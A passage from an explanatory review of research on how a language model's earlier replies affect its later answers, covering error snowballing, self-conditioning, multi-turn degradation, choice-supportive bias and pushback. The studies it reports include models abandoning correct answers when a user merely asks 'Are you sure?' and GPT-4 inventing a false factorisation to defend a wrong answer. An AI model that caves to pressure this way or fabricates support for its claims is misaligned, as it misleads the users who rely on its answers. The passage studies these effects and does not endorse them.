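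The design of the questions is better evidence. The in-character answer was Yes for half the statements and No for the other half, so a model had to take the content into account and could not succeed by repeating its most frequent answer. Loose matching could still explain some of this success, since a model that has agreed with one ruthless statement might agree with the next because the two are similar.

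### Answers that do not exist until somebody asks

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate role play with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and eventually names one, such as a teapot. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

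Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested this on four reasoning models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. After four turns of Hangman, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates, all of which fitted the game so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of runs. When the researchers kept the hidden reasoning from earlier turns, which chat software usually discards, the models passed in 82% to 98% of runs.

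Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that the word a model "chose" earlier cannot guide its next reply if the model receives only the transcript and two words fit that transcript. The reply has the same distribution whichever word the model chose. The argument holds only if the secret word could vary from game to game. A model that always picked "jazz" could answer consistently without any notes, because its weights would supply the word at every turn.

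A model could hold an attitude before a user asks about it or form one only when it answers. It might have no view of an obscure policy until asks, and then produce one that fits the essay it has just written. Its view of cockroaches is presumably in the weights from the start. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the name "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. Getting the same report every time doesn't show that the choice came first, because a model can construct the same answer anew each time.

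*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that within a single reply, the answer a model is heading towards stabilises before it appears in the text, even when that answer is wrong. This is compatible with the Hangman failures, which occur across turns.

### Telling the two apart

Copying favours words, options and formats already in the transcript. Speaker inference should also change answers to questions that the transcript never touched. If GPT-4o rates Putin more highly after praising him, either process could be the cause. Both are context window effects, so calling the shift a mere context window effect, as some have in the dispute over that experiment, does not settle which one produced it. If the model also became more favourable to other authoritarian leaders or less favourable to press freedom, that would be hard to explain by copying.

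The planted wrong answers in Nam and colleagues' science questions look more like copying. A speaker who is bad at science should make varied mistakes, whereas the models' answers converged on the planted option. (Then again, someone who has said B five times will probably say B a sixth time, so speaker inference can accommodate this too.)

If a test of one model with one wording found that earlier text did not influence answers to other questions, that would be only weak evidence against speaker inference. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) described a speaker to models with 7 to 9 billion weights, changing one attribute at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how the answers to a range of questions changed. The effects were partly predictable on new questions. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, patterns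 learned from the old wording predicted the effects less well than patterns refitted to the new wording, in all six pairs of models they tested. This happened even though the models were given a description of the speaker and did not have to infer it from earlier replies, which should make it easier for the influence to spread.

### Is this Bem's process?

Bem claimed that people judge themselves as an observer would and then take the conclusion as their own attitude. A model that infers what the speaker thinks from the transcript does something very similar to the first step, using the same mathematics. But that step alone would not usually be called self-perception, since a model that continues a scene from *Hamlet* also infers what Hamlet thinks.

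It is unclear what would count as that step in a model. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the parts. On that view, an inference about the assistant in the transcript is as close to self-inference as a model can come. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant is a better candidate for a self, because training gives it stable traits to which new evidence can be added. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives this some support. A model wrote summaries of news articles in the role of various characters and then, as the ordinary Assistant, judged whether it had written them. The less predictable a text was for the Assistant, compared with the character who had written it, the less often the model claimed to have written it. The model seems to recognize text as its own by how well it fits the Assistant, at least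 in style. This result doesn't show whether a model also treats the Assistant's past opinions as evidence of its own.

In Bem's theory, people also take circumstances into account, for example by giving less weight to praise from someone who was paid twenty dollars to give it. Bigelow and colleagues' equation has no term for circumstances, because nothing in their transcripts explained the answers except the speaker's character. Speaker inference could include one, since a model may have learned that assistants write what users request.

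A variation on their experiment could test this. The user would instruct the assistant to answer as a psychopath, then withdraw the instruction after some answers and ask about a new statement. If the model discounts the earlier answers because of the instruction, γ should fall close to zero. If it is copying, γ should stay about the same, because the earlier answers contain the same words. Discounting would still not establish self-perception, since an outside observer who saw the instruction would discount the answers too.

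## Errors that build on earlier errors

A language model that has made one mistake often makes others that it would avoid in a fresh context. Researchers have shown this effect, called error snowballing, using sums and factual questions, whose answers can be checked. It is harder to tell whether an earlier reply has distorted a later opinion, because there is no correct answer to compare the opinion with. Error snowballing is good evidence that a model's earlier words affect its later ones, but most of it can happen without the model inferring anything about its own beliefs.

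### An answer that comes before its reasons

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether various numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 were prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and was about whether a series of these flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was again always no.

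The first token was Yes or No in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is too little to test whether a large number is prime or trace a route through a large network. A model that answers first therefore often has to guess. The guess stays in the context window, and a coherent explanation has to agree with it.

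When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 10733 is prime, it said no and gave the factorisation 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. When they asked in a new session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, it correctly said no. They used the same method to check the other false claims that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made to support their answers. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%.

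These figures probably overstate the models' knowledge. Every number tested was prime, so the right answer to every check on a proposed factor was No, and a model that tended to answer No would have done well without calculating. Only about 22% of the odd numbers in that range are prime, so "not prime" was a sensible guess, but it was always wrong. This may help explain why GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of all the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. Still, GPT-4 clearly made some false claims that it would not have made if asked about them directly.

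### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that a room measures 20 square metres, and later says that tiles at €30 per square metre will cost €600. The model has reasoned correctly from a false premise, as a person who trusted the same figure would.

Suppose the user replies that the room is 15 square metres, and the model still writes €600. The model may have copied €600 because that figure was already in the transcript. Or it may have treated its earlier statement as evidence that it believes the room measures 20 square metres, and so given too little weight to the correction. Only this last process is self-inference and resembles Bem's theory.

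In cases like 10733, Zhang and colleagues' results rule out copying, because the numbers 3 and 3577 had not appeared before. Correct reasoning from a false premise does not explain the error either, because if 10733 were not prime, it would have factors, but 3 would not need to be one of them. Self-inference remains possible, but a simpler explanation is that in training text, a statement that a number is not prime often comes with a factorisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models snowball because training teaches them to continue text consistently.

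*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly attributes snowballing to the strengthening of learned associations between pieces of text. Just as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, repeated wrong answers make further wrong text more likely. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a view about what it believes. The paper reinterprets Zhang and colleagues' finding but doesn't test this explanation against self-inference.

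### How mistakes add up

Long tasks can fail without any snowballing. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. At 98% accuracy, the chance of 20 correct steps is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

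H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of finishing without an error, H is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step and 69 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles H.

Snowballing means that p itself falls after an error. In this invented example, p starts at 98% and drops by ten percentage points with each mistake, to 88% after one and 78% after two. The table compares the results over 20 steps.

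| | Accuracy stays at 98% | Accuracy falls after each error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 steps are correct | 67% | 67% |
| Average accuracy at step 20 | 98% | 88% |
| Average number of errors | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Average number of errors in runs with at least one | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The chance of a perfect run is the same in both columns, because accuracy stays at 98% until the first error. Snowballing affects only the steps after that. A researcher who counts how often a model completes a whole task without error will therefore miss snowballing, however large its effect.

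### Planting errors in the history

To study individual steps, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so p was not constant.

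A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Correct reasoning from a false premise therefore can't have caused the decline, because it would have earned full marks.

The decline could still have come from the growing length of the conversation. Sinha and colleagues therefore wrote artificial histories, in the same format as the model's replies, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, so length did some harm. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

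Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, which all have hundreds of billions of weights or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as more errors were planted in it.

Literal copying does not explain this well, because nearly every turn needs a new total. But a model could continue a looser pattern from the history, in which the totals do not match the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to how models learn a task from examples. They also suggest that the model may drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is inference about the speaker. If so, the model infers how well the speaker adds, but it need not infer that it believes any particular total.

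Models that reason before they answer did much better. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, these models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the transcript. Second, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn. Telling ordinary models to write out their steps did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

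The result may depend on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that the model wrote out and increased by one at each step. The models maintained the counter where they had failed to maintain the running total. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running total requires.

Bem's theory also predicts a smaller effect where a model already has a firm answer, and Nam and colleagues have some data on this. They had models attempt each problem fifty times, with and without planted wrong answers in the assistant turns, and compared how the problems ranked by accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the planted answers left the ranking unchanged. With two planted errors, the correlation on spatial puzzles was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for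 GPT-4.1. For the small model Gemma2-9B on hard science questions, it was 0.30 with two planted errors and about zero with ten.

Nam and colleagues take the low correlations to mean that planted errors can mislead even a model that was confident at first. If they are right, the result counts against the kind of self-inference Bem described, at least for GPT-4.1 and Gemma2-9B. However, if the planted errors pushed accuracy close to zero on every problem, the problems would barely differ in accuracy, and the correlations could be low whatever the mechanism.

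### Inherited errors in longer tasks

In realistic work, much of the compounding seems to come from correct reasoning on false premises. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on data analyses that continue over many turns. The share of failures specific to long tasks ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these was the cascade error, in which the current step is correct in itself but uses a wrong result from an earlier turn. Failures to recall earlier information were less common.

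*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorted the mistakes of agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. In 84.1% of failed runs on software engineering and computer use, the final step looked fine on its own. The paper concludes that one error makes the next far more likely. But the share of mistakes caused by earlier ones would rise even if agents made new ones at a constant rate, because later steps have more earlier mistakes that can affect them.

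Some agent failures look more like copying. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three test suites and estimate how often the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. It did so in 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 33% in WebShop, an online shopping test, and 20% in GAIA, a varied set of problems for general assistants. One shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers warn that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is subjective, so the percentages are rough.

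### Instructions spread over several turns

In ordinary chats, the first error often comes from answering too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces, which another language model, playing the user, gave one at a time. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one by one.

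Laban and Hayashi tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. When an instruction was split across several messages, the models scored on average 39% lower than when they received it whole in one message. They scored only about 5% lower when the pieces came together in a single list, so rewording explains little of the loss. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models tested with different numbers of pieces, splitting an instruction in two was enough to lower the score.

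Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into lost ability and lost reliability. They ran each conversation ten times and measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions reduced ability by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%.

This suggests that the models could still do the tasks but had become erratic, though the measures exaggerate the contrast. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. On those, if a model's successes fall from ten in ten to two in ten, its 90th percentile score is still 100 as percentiles are usually calculated, so its whole loss would appear as unreliability.

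On the code and arithmetic tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi did not control when the models answered, so other differences between the conversations may account for part of this gap. The models' solutions also grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written when the instruction came all at once, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier drafts.

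Their best evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from an experiment with reminders. The scores are averages over four of the tasks.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In one message, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In one message, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
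| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, as does the list in the second row. Yet GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Missing information cannot explain this gap, so something in the earlier conversation must be lowering the scores. The model could be reusing an earlier assumption, copying an earlier draft, or inferring what it believes from what it said, and the experiment rules out none of these.

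Newer models show similar losses. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which includes GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, the user revises the request during the conversation. Scores fell by up to about 30%, as with DeepSeek V3.2 on database queries. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that models still lose accuracy over several turns even when they can retrieve documents. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. A follow-up question may be harder than the first, so a drop like this does not show that the model's own replies caused it.

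### Hiding the earlier replies

Huang and colleagues tested the role of earlier replies directly by repeating the split-instruction test on 103 of the arithmetic problems with the assistant turns hidden. Accuracy recovered, but only in part. With the replies visible, models had built on details that they had invented, or carried forward a mistaken conclusion that the problem was impossible. The rest of the loss presumably comes from having the instruction scattered over several messages. (Hiding the replies was not the only change. The model also received an instruction to focus on the user's latest message.)

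Huang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, read 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 of them (14.3%) as damaged by earlier assistant turns. Most often, the reply stuck to the content or form of an earlier one although the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user who had received code for plotting data with UMAP asked for another method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting that suited only UMAP, apparently by copying it from the earlier code, and this introduced a bug. Without the earlier code in its context, the model wrote the new code correctly.

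In the test that drew GPT-5.2's apology, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 flagged problems in the three most common categories disappeared. This is limited evidence, because a model can hardly carry over a false claim that is no longer in its input. The researchers also reran only the flagged turns, some of which would probably have come out clean on a second attempt anyway. The test makes length an unlikely cause, but it cannot distinguish between copying, reasoning from a false premise and self-inference, because all three depend on the replies that were removed.

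The assistant turns in the paper's main experiments came from the original chat logs, and in one of the two collections older GPT-4 models wrote them. Much of what the paper calls a model's "own words" was therefore written by another model. A model can copy an error or reason from a false premise regardless of who wrote the text, but the experiments leave open whether the model treated the text as its own.

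### What reduces the damage

In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, starting a new conversation works well if the user puts the whole instruction into the first message. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into a new chat. Their table supports putting everything in one message, though the lists in it came from the researchers rather than from a model's summary. A new chat also gives the model another random draw, which can help even if the old conversation did no harm. It doesn't fix errors that the model makes in every new chat, such as the 81 trivia mistakes that Tran collected.

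Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero reduced the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came all at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it came in pieces. In practice, these models are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero, and in a long conversation a one-token difference in an early reply can lead to quite different later replies.

Reasoning before answering can prevent the first error. When Zhang and colleagues told their models to think step by step, the errors on the senator questions disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a false claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately, so a mistake in the reasoning can also lead to further errors.

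The reasoning models in Laban and Hayashi's study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, which seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning. But the tasks differ, because Sinha and colleagues' models had the whole dictionary from the start and never had to guess what the user wanted. In the split conversations, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote replies about a third longer than the other models' replies, and Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies contain more unfounded assumptions. Reasoning may keep a model's earlier arithmetic errors from causing new ones, but not keep the model from answering before it has the facts.

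Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up their context windows. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, because the next step needs only the latest total from the earlier turns, but it would fail on a task that depends on something said much earlier.

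Huang and colleagues tested several ways of shortening the history in everyday chats, with GPT-5 judging the replies. For three of the four models, reply quality was comparable to that with the full history when they kept only the last exchange or replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Replacing the earlier replies with placeholders gave comparable quality for only one model. Their standard for "comparable" is generous, since it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals. When the history contained the model's own replies, placeholders often worked about as well as the full text, but also removing the user's messages was always clearly worse.

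Huang and colleagues found that models often did better when shown summaries of their earlier replies than when shown the full replies, which they tended to rehash. This fits copying better than self-inference. A summary removes most of the wording and detail that a model could copy, but it keeps the model's earlier position, so the model should still be able to infer its present belief from it. However, the comparison covers mostly practical requests, which give a model little reason to infer what it believes.

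## What happens when a model can see its own first answer

A long earlier reply gives a model many things to copy or build on. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, reduced the earlier reply to a single letter. A model chose between two answers and then chose again, with its first choice either visible or hidden. Models mostly kept a first choice they could see and became more confident in it. This is choice-supportive bias, which means being more confident in an answer because one can see that one chose it earlier. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, cites a 2026 version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

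### The two-turn design

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had to pick a city's latitude from two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always about 50% above or below the right one, which made the task hard enough that Gemma got about three in four questions right.

The second turn repeated the question and Gemma's reply, such as "My answer is b", with the letter either shown or replaced by "xx". In the next message, the user told Gemma that another language model, trained on the same data, had also answered and was right a stated percentage of the time, from 50% to 100%. This adviser, which did not exist, agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of answer display, advice and stated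 accuracy.

The researchers read Gemma's first answer and its confidence from the probabilities it gave "a" and "b", so they knew both even when Gemma could not see the answer. They rescaled these probabilities with a temperature of 3.3, which best matched confidence to accuracy on a separate set of questions.

Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first choice. With a model, the condition in which both answers read "xx" is a clean baseline. It adds no information, so any difference between the two answers comes from random sampling or the changed wording of the prompt.

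### Sticking with a visible answer

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser did not disagree, it never changed its answer. When the first answer was hidden and there was no advice, the averages imply that it changed its answer in about 12% of cases. Kumaran and colleagues call all of these changes of mind, but a model that cannot see its first answer is just answering the question again.

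Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra confidence was unjustified, because without opposing advice Gemma never changed a visible answer and so was right exactly as often as before.

These two findings are less independent than they look. "Confidence" on the second turn is the rescaled probability that Gemma writes the letter of its first answer again after "My final answer is:". Anything that makes repetition more likely, including plain copying, raises this number. The researchers had checked that confidence matched accuracy, but only for first answers, when Gemma had no earlier letter to repeat.

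Asking a model how sure it is would not necessarily help, because its stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than its estimate of the truth. Kumaran had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to stand by the answer or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models gave their first answers mostly predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

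### Comparison with an ideal observer

The adviser's stated accuracy allowed Kumaran and colleagues to calculate how far each piece of advice should have moved the model. The calculation is Bayes' rule again. If the adviser disagrees and is right with probability r, then

new odds of the first answer = old odds × (1 − r) / r

If the adviser agrees, the fraction is the other way up.

Suppose the model is 80% sure of b, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy answers a. The adviser had a 0.3 chance of answering a if b is right, and a 0.7 chance if a is right. The odds of b therefore fall to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. The model should keep its answer but lose 17 points of confidence. If the adviser had agreed, the odds would have risen to 4 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 9.3 to 1, and the model should have become 90% sure.

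With its first answer hidden, Gemma moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed, but only about 1.1 times as far when the adviser agreed. In the example, a shift 2.58 times too large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to a. With the first answer visible, and after a correction for the boost from seeing it, the figure for disagreement was still 2.0. (These ratios are rough summaries. An adviser who is right half the time should cause no shift at all, and a ratio to zero is undefined.)

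An ideal observer gives up its answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma on 10,000 questions at each level of adviser accuracy and found that, when its first answer was hidden, it gave up that answer much more readily than an ideal observer would.

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
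|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser's accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance on a question with two options, yet its disagreement usually made Gemma reverse answers it was 70% sure of. Switching fell steeply above these thresholds, probably partly because Gemma gave its answers at a much lower temperature (1) than the researchers used for the confidence scores (3.3).

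The two biases can offset each other. When Gemma's answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was on average 0.30 below the ideal. When its answer was visible and there was no advice, its confidence was 0.21 above the ideal. When its answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was 0.09 above. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, the difference in this last condition was less than 0.01, so a researcher who tested only that condition might have concluded that the model weighed advice almost perfectly.

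### Other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models with fewer questions, only 150 per condition for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave GPT-4o and o1-preview a version with closer options, because the original was too easy for GPT-4o.

| Model | Fall in changed answers when the first was visible (points) | Changed answers under opposing advice, first answer hidden | Same, first answer visible | Rise in confidence from seeing the answer | Shift under opposing advice, relative to the ideal |
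|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

GPT-4o's average combines very different results. With no advice, it changed 35.2% of its hidden answers but only 0.7% of its visible ones. When the adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer made little difference. A small DeepSeek model, asked which of two numbers was divisible by 8, could not use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

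All these models are now old. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports signs of the bias across 19 models, using tasks adapted from research on people. The results are less uniform in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*. Lee and Park (2026) put models' earlier decisions about Korean student dilemmas back into the context window, and the rate at which models reversed them ranged from 1% to 85%. Without a comparison in which the decision stays hidden, we can't tell whether seeing it made a reversal less likely, but some models clearly do not just stick to what they said.

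### Copying or ownership

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma kept its visible answers simply by copying the answer letter. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was left in place, so it must have been using the question as well as the letter.

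This rules out blind copying, but copying could still be one influence among several. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a visible letter adds 2 to the log odds of repeating it. If a model is 75% sure of a latitude, this raises its confidence to 96%. If it is almost certain that a number is odd, with log odds of −6 for calling it even, the letter raises them only to −4, which is still a probability below 2%. The same push would look like a strong bias on the hard question and almost none on the easy one. Gemma also kept about a quarter of the planted wrong answers, on a task it otherwise never got wrong. (The fictitious adviser sometimes supported them, which may have contributed.)

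Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the effect arises because models trust what is in the context window over what they recall from their weights. They invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the facts were in the context window too. Gemma still changed 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible. The paper's main text describes this effect as no smaller than the original, but a figure caption describes it as significantly smaller. The raw gap was 16 points, compared with 19 in the original experiment, so most of the effect remained.

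The best evidence against copying came from changing who had supposedly given the first answer. The user told Gemma that it came from another model of similar size, whose accuracy was unknown. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gemma could copy the visible letter as easily as before, but seeing it no longer had a detectable effect.

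This is the opposite of what an ideal observer would do. Another model's answer is new evidence because it may reflect information that Gemma lacks, whereas Gemma's own answer comes from information it can use again on the second turn. An answer from a model of unknown accuracy may deserve little weight, but Gemma's own answer deserves hardly any more.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. That describes the pattern but doesn't explain what produces it. Gemma might treat its answer as a sign that it had good reason to choose it, which would be close to Bem's theory. Or it might have learned from human writing that people usually stand by their own statements and freely correct those of others. In either case, the bias would disappear when the user attributes the answer to another model.

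### Why the same model also gives way

Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21, opposing advice lowered it by 0.48, and supporting advice raised it by only 0.09. The tendencies to stick with an answer and to give in to objections can therefore both affect the same reply. The model tends to keep its answer when nobody objects, but often changes it after an objection.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings, which can reward deference, makes models too sensitive to disagreement. But they note that deference alone should also make a model overvalue agreement, and their models hardly did. Deference also doesn't explain why a model would be harder to persuade when it can see its own answer.

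Models were already well known to abandon correct answers when users challenged them. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT "Are you sure?" after it had answered a question correctly. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, its accuracy fell from 67% to 22%, a loss of two thirds of its correct answers. Random guessing would have lost only half, so the question must have pushed ChatGPT towards the opposite answer. In arithmetic, ChatGPT changed fewer correct answers when questioned this way, but it often changed them when the user suggested a specific wrong answer.

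Because Xie and colleagues challenged only right answers, they could not see whether the same challenge would have led the model to fix wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both. He told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a reply before he read off their final choice among four options. If a model's initial accuracy is a, it abandons a share k of its right answers and it corrects a share c of its wrong ones, then accuracy changes by

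Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's first answers raises its accuracy whenever a, the share it got right at first, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it got 660 right at first, then abandoned about 90 of those answers and corrected about 147 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Much of what looks like harmful caving in tests with short replies may happen because the models had no room to work out whether the user was right.

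How much a model could write before giving its final answer also affected how often it changed its mind. When Lee made another of the models, OLMo-2 7B, choose its final option immediately, it never changed an answer, right or wrong. When it could write a full reply, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers. Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma answer in a fixed form without reasoning, which may have made it keep visible answers more often than it would in an ordinary chat. But o1-preview reasons before it answers, and seeing its first answer reduced its changes more than it did for any of the other models.

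OLMo-2 began about 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right", but still kept most of its correct answers. If a model always made its answer consistent with its latest words, these concessions should have led it to switch. Here, they had little effect on which answer it chose.

Models, including newer ones, vary widely in how many right answers they abandon when challenged compared with how many wrong ones they correct. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights abandoned over 40% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro abandoned two right answers and corrected seven wrong ones after being asked "Are you sure?", while another model abandoned 72 and corrected six. *Consistency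 of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that most of nine reasoning models averaged 95% to 99% accuracy through repeated challenges, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Kumaran and colleagues connect their result to a theory of human confidence in which people use their own choices as stand-ins for the evidence behind them. This can be reasonable. Someone who worked through a long sum yesterday and remembers only the result should trust it to some extent, because it carries information from work she can no longer see. The result adds no information if she still has the work in front of her.

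Let K be everything the model knows that bears on a question. After it has answered b, the odds that b is right are

odds given K × P(it answers b given K, if b is right) / P(it answers b given K, if a is right)

Once K is fixed, the answer depends only on the random draw that picks the token. That draw does not depend on the city's true latitude, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds should not change.

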